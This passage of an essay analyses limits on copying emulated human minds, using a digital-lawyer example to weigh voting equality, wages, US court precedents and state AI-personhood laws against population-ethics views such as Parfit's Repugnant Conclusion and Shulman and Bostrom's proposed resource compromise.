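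Protecting equal votes doesn't require the same limit on copying as keeping wages high. A thousand clans of 10,000 members each could elect a government without any one clan controlling it, even if all 10 million lawyers earned only 2 dollars an hour. For elections, how fast the electorate grows and how many of the new voters come from the same original matter more than the total number of copies. The voting argument therefore supports slow copying and limits on clan size, but not holding the number of lawyers at 100,000 to keep their wage at 20 dollars an hour.

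### Districts, residence and naturalisation

Democracies already have rules to stop some votes from counting for more than others. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the US Supreme Court ruled that both houses of a state legislature must be elected from districts of roughly equal population. The case came from Alabama, which had last redrawn its districts in 1901. Lowndes County, with about 15,000 people, and Jefferson County, with more than 600,000, each elected one state senator.

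The ruling supports giving each existing copy an equal vote, but it doesn't settle how many copies there may be. Equal districts could make representation less equal if copies counted as residents but couldn't vote. Suppose a state has a million human voters and 10 million copies, and all the copies are in data centres in a town with 10,000 human voters. If the state draws eleven districts of a million residents each, the town fills about ten of them. Its 10,000 human voters would elect ten representatives, and the state's other 990,000 would elect one.

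Before the Civil War, the US Constitution counted three-fifths of enslaved people when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, so slave states gained seats from people who couldn't vote. A country that denied copies the vote would also have to leave them out of the count for allotting seats, or the owners of data centres would have a political reason to make more copies.

Residence rules are closer to the problem of the would-be mayor, since one of their purposes is to stop people from moving somewhere just to vote. Tennessee once made newcomers wait a year before voting. In *Dunn v. Blumstein* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down that rule and suggested that thirty days was long enough to prevent fraud. Running 1,001 copies for thirty days would cost about $1.4 million, but only about $1,400 at a thousandth of normal speed. If the law counted experienced time instead, a copy running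 at a thousand times normal speed could get through thirty days in 43 minutes, so the law would have to count both calendar time and experienced time.

Immigrants to the United States usually have to live there for five years as permanent residents before they can apply for citizenship. Running a copy at normal speed for five years would cost 87,600 dollars, too much for most people who only want an extra vote. But copies that work would earn enough to cover this cost, even at the lowest wage that keeps them running. A five-year wait would therefore delay the votes of a firm's 10 million lawyers without making those votes more expensive.

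One commenter in *Ideas wanted* suggested a waiting period for another reason, to give copies time to grow apart from their originals. Parents can teach their children their values, but the children can't vote for eighteen years. Others replied that emulations could shape their copies' views more precisely than parents can. If a government required copies to disagree with their originals, it might as well skip the vote and set policy itself.

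Naturalisation is a precedent for controlling how quickly an electorate grows. Citizens decide how many foreigners may join them, but they generally don't limit how many children other citizens have. If a copy counts as a new person at all, it resembles an immigrant because it arrives as an adult, but it also resembles a child because a member of the community made it. Unlike migration, copying adds a voter without removing one from another country.

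### Who would set the limit

If existing voters set the limit, they may make it too tight. Suppose the 100,000 lawyers vote on whether to admit 10,000 more. The wage would fall from 20 dollars an hour to 19.07, so each lawyer would lose 93 cents an hour. Each newcomer would earn about 17 dollars an hour above running cost, and clients would gain about 98,000 dollars an hour altogether. Together, these gains would be nearly three times the lawyers' losses.

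But the newcomers don't exist yet, so they can't vote. If there are a million clients, each gains only about ten cents an hour and has much less reason to campaign than the lawyers do.

The limit the lawyers want also depends on who collects the rent. If every copy keeps its own wage, the original thousand lawyers lose money as soon as one copy is made, so they would prefer none. If the originals collect whatever their copies earn above running cost, they do best with 2.5 million lawyers, the number a single clan would choose if it controlled the profession. Leaving the rent with the copies protects existing copies but gives them a strong reason to keep others out.

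Human voters would be divided over how tightly to limit copying, because clients want cheap contracts and human lawyers don't. Anyone who feared being outvoted by digital minds would also want a tight limit. Shulman and Bostrom think preserving some property rights and privileges for humans could be a defensible compromise, and compare it to the protection that societies give to the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. They suggest making this compromise last by creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it. Each mind could then have an equal vote, but whoever designed the majority would already have decided the most important questions.

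Alabama's legislators had a similar conflict of interest. The state constitution required them to redraw the districts every ten years, but those elected from small districts had good reason not to, and the legislature didn't do it for sixty years, until a court forced it to.

A court could enforce a copying limit too, if the law set the limit by a formula that didn't depend on the lawyers' consent. For example, the law might require the government to issue more licences whenever the wage rose above 20 dollars. If clients became willing to pay 5 per cent more for the same amount of work, the government could issue about 10 per cent more licences and keep the wage at 20 dollars.

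The best time to agree on a formula would be before anyone has made many copies. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that it is easier to agree on how to share the wealth from advanced AI while nobody knows who will get it. Once 100,000 lawyers depend on the limit, changing it will be much harder.

### Laws against AI personhood

American states have begun to pass laws that would deny votes to digital minds, though mostly for other reasons. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws declaring that AI can't have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed theirs between 2022 and 2024, and Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. In April 2026 Tennessee excluded AI, software programs and "any type of machine" from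 its legal code's definition of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

Lawmakers have mainly worried about today's AI. Tennessee's sponsors mentioned attempts to put chatbots on the ballot in Wyoming and abroad (Tennessee House GOP, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). A chatbot that runs for office still needs other people's votes, so it doesn't matter how many copies of it there are. Oklahoma's sponsor said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and mentioned people trying to marry AI companions (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). A Kentucky bill would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

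An emulation is a software program, though, so Tennessee's definition would seem to exclude a copy of a Tennessee voter, even one that remembered voting there.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further by preventing AI systems from owning property and giving whatever they earned to the people responsible for them. It defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" and produce outputs by computation, which would probably include an emulation. A copy then couldn't own its permit or keep its wages. If Ohio passed the bill and later limited the number of emulated lawyers to 100,000, their owners would collect the 18 dollars an hour. The bill doesn't mention voting or limit the number of copies. According to the Ohio House of Representatives' page *House Bill 469*, the bill is in a House committee that has not yet reported it.

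The Regulatory Review's article criticises these laws for having no expiry date and no procedure for scientific review. It suggests requiring legislatures to renew them every ten years. Otherwise, a law written for chatbots could still be in force when the first person is emulated, and the emulation could not vote on repealing it.

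## The objection that a limit forgoes lives worth living

A limit of 100,000 lawyers prevents as many as 9.9 million copies from being made, and those copies have no say in the limit because they don't exist. If copies would have lives worth living even on 2 dollars an hour, each copy prevented is a good life forgone. The limit is meant to help digital minds, but it would then help a few of them by preventing most of the others from existing.

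In a comment under *Superintelligence 18*, someone, apparently Hanson, argued that universal abundance requires strong limits on population growth, which bring abundance to those who already exist and the worst possible poverty to those who don't exist yet. Someone who never exists isn't poor, so the objection must be that a world with fewer good lives is worse. Whether it is depends on how to compare populations of different sizes, which is the subject of population ethics.

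### The Repugnant Conclusion

According to the total view, one population is better than another if its sum of welfare is greater. Ten people with a welfare of 5 each are as good as fifty people with a welfare of 1. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that this view has a troubling implication: for any population of ten billion people with wonderful lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Having ten million lawyers who earn just their running cost, instead of 100,000 prosperous ones, looks like a small version of it.

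Dropping the total view doesn't remove the problem, because Parfit reached much the same conclusion by steps that look harmless. Suppose there are 1,000 people whose welfare is 10, and we add another 1,000 whose welfare is 4 and who have no effect on the first group. Adding good lives that harm nobody doesn't seem to make things worse. Now suppose we share resources more evenly, so that all 2,000 people have a welfare of 8. Total welfare rises from 14,000 to 16,000 and everyone is equally well off, which seems better. So 2,000 people at 8 are better than 1,000 at 10, and repeating the steps leads to an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers and economists have since proved that any ranking of populations that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must give up some other principle that most people find obvious.

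Copying breaks the first step of Parfit's argument, because the newcomers do affect everyone else. Bayesian Investor Blog's *Turning the Repugnant Conclusion into Utopia* (2009) argues that if minds compete for a fixed supply of matter and each new mind lowers the welfare of the others, creating more minds does not merely add good lives. The same is true of the lawyers, whose wage falls with every copy. But this blocks only Parfit's stepwise argument. Someone who holds the total view can subtract the existing lawyers' losses from the new lawyers' gains and may still find that more copies are better.

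The same post suggests that the conclusion seems repugnant largely because evolution made beings that suffer when they have fewer resources than they evolved to use. Designers could make minds that are happy with very little, so a large population need not be unhappy. This works only if a mind's welfare doesn't depend on how much matter or energy it has. If it does, adding minds leaves less for each, and there is again a trade-off between the number of minds and how well each one lives.

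### Hanson's defence of a crowded world

Hanson thinks that a world of many poor but willing workers could be good, since their originals chose many poorer copies over one richer self. In a later passage, which *Superintelligence 18* reprints, he compares critics of such a future to parents who disown a child. Foragers often despised the way farmers lived, and farmers despised industrial life, so he expects people today to recoil from the lives of their descendants. He asks critics to look closely at what those descendants would enjoy and take pride in before rejecting their era, which might contain far more lives worth living and better prevent civilisation's extinction. If critics still reject it, he says he can't be confident that they are wrong.

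He also points out in *The Age of Em* that wages near subsistence were normal for nearly all humans until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion people still live on them. Caplan, on Econlib, imagines telling a middle-class American that her child will live on a subsistence wage, like almost every human and animal in history, and he thinks this would make her feel worse. He is right that a common fate can be a bad one. But the parent compares a poor life with a comfortable one for the same child, while Hanson compares a poor life with no life. She might be horrified by her child's prospects and still not wish the child had never been born.

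*In Praise of Low Needs*, a post by Hanson on Overcoming Bias, raises the further worry that people who attend mostly to higher needs such as self-fulfilment may grow and innovate less. Hanson doubts that such creatures could fill the universe. If he is right, keeping the population of copies small and comfortable might mean fewer lives in distant generations as well as in its own. But he presents this as a suspicion, and comfortable copies with money to spare might pay for more research than copies who spend everything on electricity.

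### The best number of copies on the total view

The total view doesn't always favour more copies, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a society of digital minds shares 1,000 units of energy equally each year, and a mind's welfare is ln(*c*), the natural logarithm of the units *c* it consumes in a year. A mind that gets one unit then has a welfare of zero, which is a neutral life. Welfare is negative below that level and rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles.

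If each mind consumes 1.05 units, there is enough for 952 minds with a welfare of only 0.05 each, and total welfare is 46. If each consumes 2.72 units, there are 368 minds with a welfare of 1 each, and the total is 368. If each consumes 10 units, there are 100 minds with a welfare of 2.3 each, and the total is 230.

Free copying pushes each mind's consumption down to its running cost, so the case for a limit depends on how good life is at that level. If the running cost provides 1.05 units of consumption, a limit of 100 minds raises total welfare fivefold. If it provides 3 units, free copying leads to 333 minds and a total welfare of 366, almost the highest possible, and the limit would reduce that total by more than a third. Free copying and the limit produce equal total welfare if the running cost provides about 1.37 units.

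Total welfare is highest when each mind consumes *e* (about 2.72) units of energy. If each mind consumes *c* units, a new mind gains a welfare of ln(*c*). It also takes *c* units from the others, who lose 1/*c* of welfare per unit, so together they lose 1. Adding a mind therefore raises the total as long as ln(*c*) is more than 1, which means *c* is more than *e*.

This assumes that newcomers produce nothing. If output grows with the number of workers as *N*^*a* and everyone shares it equally, each new worker adds *a* times the average output, so the others give up only (1 − *a*) × *c*. The best consumption is then

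*c* = e^(1−*a*)

times the neutral level. In the earlier growth example, where land had an exponent of 0.1 and capital grew in step with the workers, *a* is 0.9 and the best consumption is only about 11 per cent above neutral. The more each newcomer produces, the closer the best population comes to Parfit's crowded world.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how a digital mind's welfare depends on its energy supply. If welfare levelled off at a ceiling, as 1 − 1/*c* does, the best consumption with a fixed budget would be 2 instead of 2.72. But the method is old. In the 1950s the economist James Meade worked out that a population is at its optimum when the welfare of the last person added just makes up for what everyone else loses by sharing with them. Partha Dasgupta has developed the theory since the late 1960s.

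In the lawyer example, the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples, so their total earnings grow with the square root of their number and *a* is 0.5. The best wage is then 1.65 times whatever a neutral life costs. This table gives the total welfare of the lawyers, in millions of units, for different costs of a neutral life:

| Cost of a neutral life (dollars an hour) | 10 million lawyers at 2 dollars | 2.5 million at 4 dollars | 100,000 at 20 dollars |
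|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13.9 | 5.2 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| 5 | −9.2 | −0.56 | 0.14 |

A neutral life can cost more than the running cost if the bare minimum that keeps a copy at work leaves it miserable. On the total view, a limit of 100,000 is better than one of 2.5 million only if a neutral life costs more than about 3.74 dollars, nearly twice the running cost. So someone who holds that view might well support some limit, but would support one as tight as 100,000 only if life on the running cost alone is bad. The table also leaves out the clients, who gain a great deal from cheap contracts. Their gains strengthen the case against a tight limit, though money matters less to clients who are already rich.

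However, the total view gives no reason to think that employers would make the right copies. An employer copies whoever drafts contracts cheaply, whether or not she enjoys it. Someone maximizing welfare would use the same energy to run what Shulman and Bostrom call "super-beneficiaries", minds that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. If welfare grows more slowly than the energy a mind needs as minds get bigger, the best use of the energy is a vast number of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a coincidence if minds of human size were best. A limit on lawyers therefore forgoes welfare only if nobody would put the spare hardware to better use.

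Part of that hardware could run the existing copies faster, which would give them more hours of life. A lawyer who earns 20 dollars an hour could pay to run at ten times normal speed and spend nine of every ten hours she experiences on leisure. The 100,000 lawyers would then live a million hours for every hour that passes. That is a tenth of the hours that 10 million lawyers would live at normal speed, but most of that million would be free time.

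### Average and critical-level views

According to the average view, one population is better than another if its average welfare is higher. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it implies that giving all 1,000 units to a single mind would be best in the energy example. It can also imply that adding miserable people is an improvement if the existing people are even more miserable.

Critical-level views are less extreme. They set a level above neutral, and a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above that level. Each life then counts for its welfare minus the critical level. With a critical level of 1, the energy example looks like this:

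| Consumption per mind | Number of minds | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 952 | 46 | 0.05 | −906 |
| 2.72 | 368 | 368 | 1 | 0 |
| 7.39 | 135 | 271 | 2 | 135 |
| 10 | 100 | 230 | 2.3 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 7 | 6.9 | 6 |

The population that is best on the total view has no value on this critical-level view, and a limit of 100 minds is nearly ideal. But critical levels also have an ugly consequence. Creating 100 minds with a welfare of 0.5 counts as −50, while creating ten with a welfare of −2 counts as −30, so it would be better to create the ten miserable minds than the 100 who are glad to be alive.

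Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* objects that maximising total wellbeing makes no sense for families deciding how many children to have, or for states deciding whether to encourage births. Hardly any parents reason that way. The post describes the extra children as having miserable lives that are not quite bad enough for them to regret being born. Picturing such lives may explain some of the disgust people feel at Parfit's crowded world. But a life above the neutral level is by definition good for whoever lives it, so people who picture it as miserable may be putting the neutral level too low.

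*For The People Who Are Still Alive*, an online essay, raises a different objection. It supposes that the universe is so large that every possible baby is born somewhere. If 999 of every 1,000 babies live in happy regions, it argues, those regions should not have ten times as many babies with a tenth of the quality of life, because the extra babies would have existed somewhere anyway. That premise is speculative, but copying raises a similar question without it. The ten-millionth copy of a lawyer, drafting the same contracts in the same office, adds very little that the other copies don't already experience. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of one program produce twice the experience, so for them this makes no difference. Anyone who thinks exact repetition adds nothing would count fewer lives lost to a limit on the size of clans.

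### Do we owe anything to people we could create?

Many people would say that the objection rests on a mistake, because we have duties to people who exist but none to create more of them. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended this position in 1973, and Shulman and Bostrom give his slogan as "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". Views that assess an action by how it affects particular people are called person-affecting views.

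A strict person-affecting view, which counts only those who exist now, doesn't clearly support a copying limit, because it ignores the poverty of future copies as well as their happiness. If there are 1,000 lawyers and nobody has copied them yet, free copying costs them a total of 198,000 dollars an hour and saves their clients 19.8 million. The clients could cover the lawyers' losses a hundred times over.

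Shulman and Bostrom also object that the strict version would give us no moral reason to protect later generations from climate change. It holds that an action can be wrong only if it harms someone who exists or would have existed anyway, but climate policy affects who meets whom and when, and so which people are born. They suggest that weaker versions, which give existing people extra weight, would appeal to more people.

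*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post written for Arb Research, accepts the climate argument but denies that it settles whether making happy people is good. Someone can think that whoever lives in 2100 should live well without seeing any reason to ensure that more people are alive then. This view supports a copying limit better than any other discussed here, because a limit would improve the lives of whoever exists, and the lives it prevented would not count as a loss.

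The philosopher John Broome has raised a difficulty for the view that adding such a life is neutral. Suppose that adding a copy who earns 4 dollars an hour makes the world neither better nor worse, and that the same is true of adding her at 20 dollars an hour. The two worlds with the copy would then seem to be equally good. But they aren't, because the copy is better off in the second. So "neutral" can't mean "equally good", and it is hard to find another meaning that still lets us weigh such lives against anything.

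Shulman and Bostrom also describe asymmetric views, citing Johann Frick. On these views, we have no duty to create good lives, but we have strong reasons not to create lives that aren't worth living. This favours a limit even if nearly all copies would be happy. If 1 per cent of the 10 million lawyers were miserable, free copying would add 100,000 bad lives, and the 9.9 million good ones would not make up for them. But every human birth also carries some risk of a miserable life, so the same reasoning seems to count against having children.

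Some philosophers hold instead that good lives can offset bad ones, even if we otherwise have no duty to create good lives. Shulman and Bostrom cite Teruji Thomas for such a view. On this view, the 100,000 miserable lawyers would give society a reason to create enough happy minds to offset them, and a limit on copying could prevent this.

### If many copies fall below the neutral level

When most lives are barely above neutral, a few bad ones can outweigh them. If each copy's running cost buys 1.05 units of energy, 19 copies with a welfare of 0.05 have a total of 0.95, and a single copy with a welfare of −1 outweighs them. If it buys 3 units, the total would be negative only if more than half of the copies had a welfare of −1.

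Hanson's test for a good life is whether the original would agree to the copy, but selection makes such agreement weak evidence. People on subsistence wages have usually gone on living, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because they may have done so out of fear of death or for the sake of their children. Surveys summarised in Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) show that people in poverty don't share some outsiders' romantic view of their lives. That is a reason not to assume that poor copies would be content, though they wouldn't be hungry or ill.

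Mistakes about copies also don't average out as mistakes about different people do. If one copy of a lawyer finds her work unbearable, the others probably do too. Suppose lawmakers think a neutral life is equally likely to cost 1 dollar an hour or 5. Averaging the figures in the table gives an expected total of −1.1 million units for the 10 million lawyers under unlimited copying, 0.2 million for the limit of 100,000, and 1.5 million for the looser limit of 2.5 million. Unlimited copying would be better than the looser limit only if lawmakers were more than 71 per cent sure that a neutral life costs 1 dollar.

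A moderate limit can be the best choice on the total view simply because nobody knows how the copies would feel. Lawmakers could find out by letting a few thousand copies run first and raising the limit if they did well. A limit that was too high would be much harder to correct, because the only quick way to get from 10 million digital lawyers to 100,000 is to switch most of them off.

### Uncertainty about morality itself

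Lawmakers may also be unsure which of these views is right. Shulman and Bostrom note that the outcome then depends on how lawmakers handle the uncertainty. One method multiplies how good each option is on each view by the probability that the view is true. Suppose a lawmaker gives the total view a 10 per cent chance, gives a 90 per cent chance to the view that only existing people count, and thinks that a neutral life costs 50 cents an hour. On the total view, free copying is better than the limit of 100,000 by about 13.5 million units, or 1.35 million after multiplying by the 10 per cent probability. The original thousand lawyers are better off under the limit by about 2,300 units in total. Even before counting the clients, the method favours free copying, although she thinks the total view is probably false, because the difference between the options is so much larger on that view.

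A larger population doesn't always make copying better, however. If she thought that a neutral life cost 5 dollars, the ten million poor lives would count heavily against copying. Even at 50 cents, they would count against it on a view with a critical level of 2, because a copy earning 2 dollars an hour would have a welfare of only about 1.4. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that uncertainty should lead people to set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if those people think that creating super-beneficiaries would be the best use of everything.

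### The 99.99 per cent compromise

The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that humans have a reason not to create beings with stronger claims than their own, since they might then owe those beings everything they have. Shulman and Bostrom look for a bargain instead, and compare three ways of dividing the world's resources:

- Humans get all of them.
- Super-beneficiaries get all of them.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

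On the total view, the third division is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be more than 90 per cent as good as the first from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the world much richer. Each side would therefore give up little by agreeing to it in advance, and the agreement would protect both from the worst outcome. They add that such a policy should include measures against creating extremely bad lives, which almost everyone wants to avoid.

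The 90 per cent figure is the weak point. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the paper doesn't argue for it, and suggests that it relies on extra wealth mattering less and less to people who are already rich. That is probably right, but wealth would have to lose its value very quickly. If human welfare followed the logarithm used above, 0.01 per cent would be 90 per cent as good as everything only if everything amounted to 10^40 times the neutral level for each human. If welfare levelled off at a ceiling, as 1 − 1/*c* does, 100,000 times the neutral level would be enough. The bargain is good for humans if there is a limit to how well a human life can go. According to the same post, Bostrom has written elsewhere that people might discover new and expensive ways to be very happy, in which case there may be no such limit within reach.

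In their 2023 paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest larger shares for humans. They think there is a plausible case for giving everybody access to a fantastically good life, and a weaker one for leaving present-day humanity in control of something like 10 per cent of all accessible resources. On the total view, leaving humanity that 10 per cent would forgo about a tenth of the possible value of the future.

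Neither version of the bargain settles how many digital minds should share what they get, but the same method could be used to decide this. In the energy example, a society could reserve 100 of the 1,000 units for ten minds that consume 10 each, and spread the rest among 331 minds at 2.72 each. Total welfare would be 354, which is 96 per cent of the maximum, and the ten would have very good lives. But they would need to own their energy, because if they depended on wages, competition from the other 331 would lower their pay.

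### Delaying lives and forgoing them

On the total view, the loss from a limit also depends on how long the limit lasts. Bostrom and Shulman point out that total views "are not impatient", since a good life counts the same whenever and wherever someone lives it. A rule that only slows copying may postpone lives without reducing their number by much.

Suppose the law lets the number of digital lawyers grow by 5 per cent a year from 100,000, with no upper limit. They reach 10 million after about 94 years. Compared with having 10 million from the start, the rule forgoes roughly 740 million years of lawyers' lives. If the profession then stays at that size for a million years, the loss is less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the total years of life. A permanent limit of 100,000 would forgo 99 per cent of that total.

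The slow rule wouldn't protect wages for ever. If demand for contracts doesn't grow, the wage falls from 20 dollars to 2 over the 94 years. But the delay would give researchers time to learn whether copies that earn only their running cost have good lives, and lawmakers time to impose a permanent limit if those lives aren't good.

A limit that rises with demand, like the growth-linked allowance of free copies, could keep the wage at 20 dollars. If clients became willing to pay 5 per cent more every year, the number of lawyers could grow by about 10 per cent a year and reach 10 million in 47 years, with each lawyer earning ten times her running cost. Free copying would by then have produced a billion lawyers. The limited population is always a hundredth the size of the unlimited one, or 47 years behind it. While the economy grows, the limit delays these additional lives. Once growth stops,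 because technology can't improve for ever or the energy runs short, the gap becomes permanent, and those lives never happen unless the limit is relaxed and the wage falls.

Delay also loses some energy, because uncollected sunlight is gone, whereas uranium left in the ground can run a mind later. The Sun should shine for about another five billion years, so a century of uncollected sunlight is about one part in fifty million of what is left. Bostrom and Shulman expect that whatever influence total views have would mostly affect resources in faraway galaxies in the distant future. If so, people who hold the total view could accept a strict limit on Earth for a century or two and give up almost nothing, provided they could trust later voters to lift it, though the lawyers who already have places would have a strong reason to vote against that.
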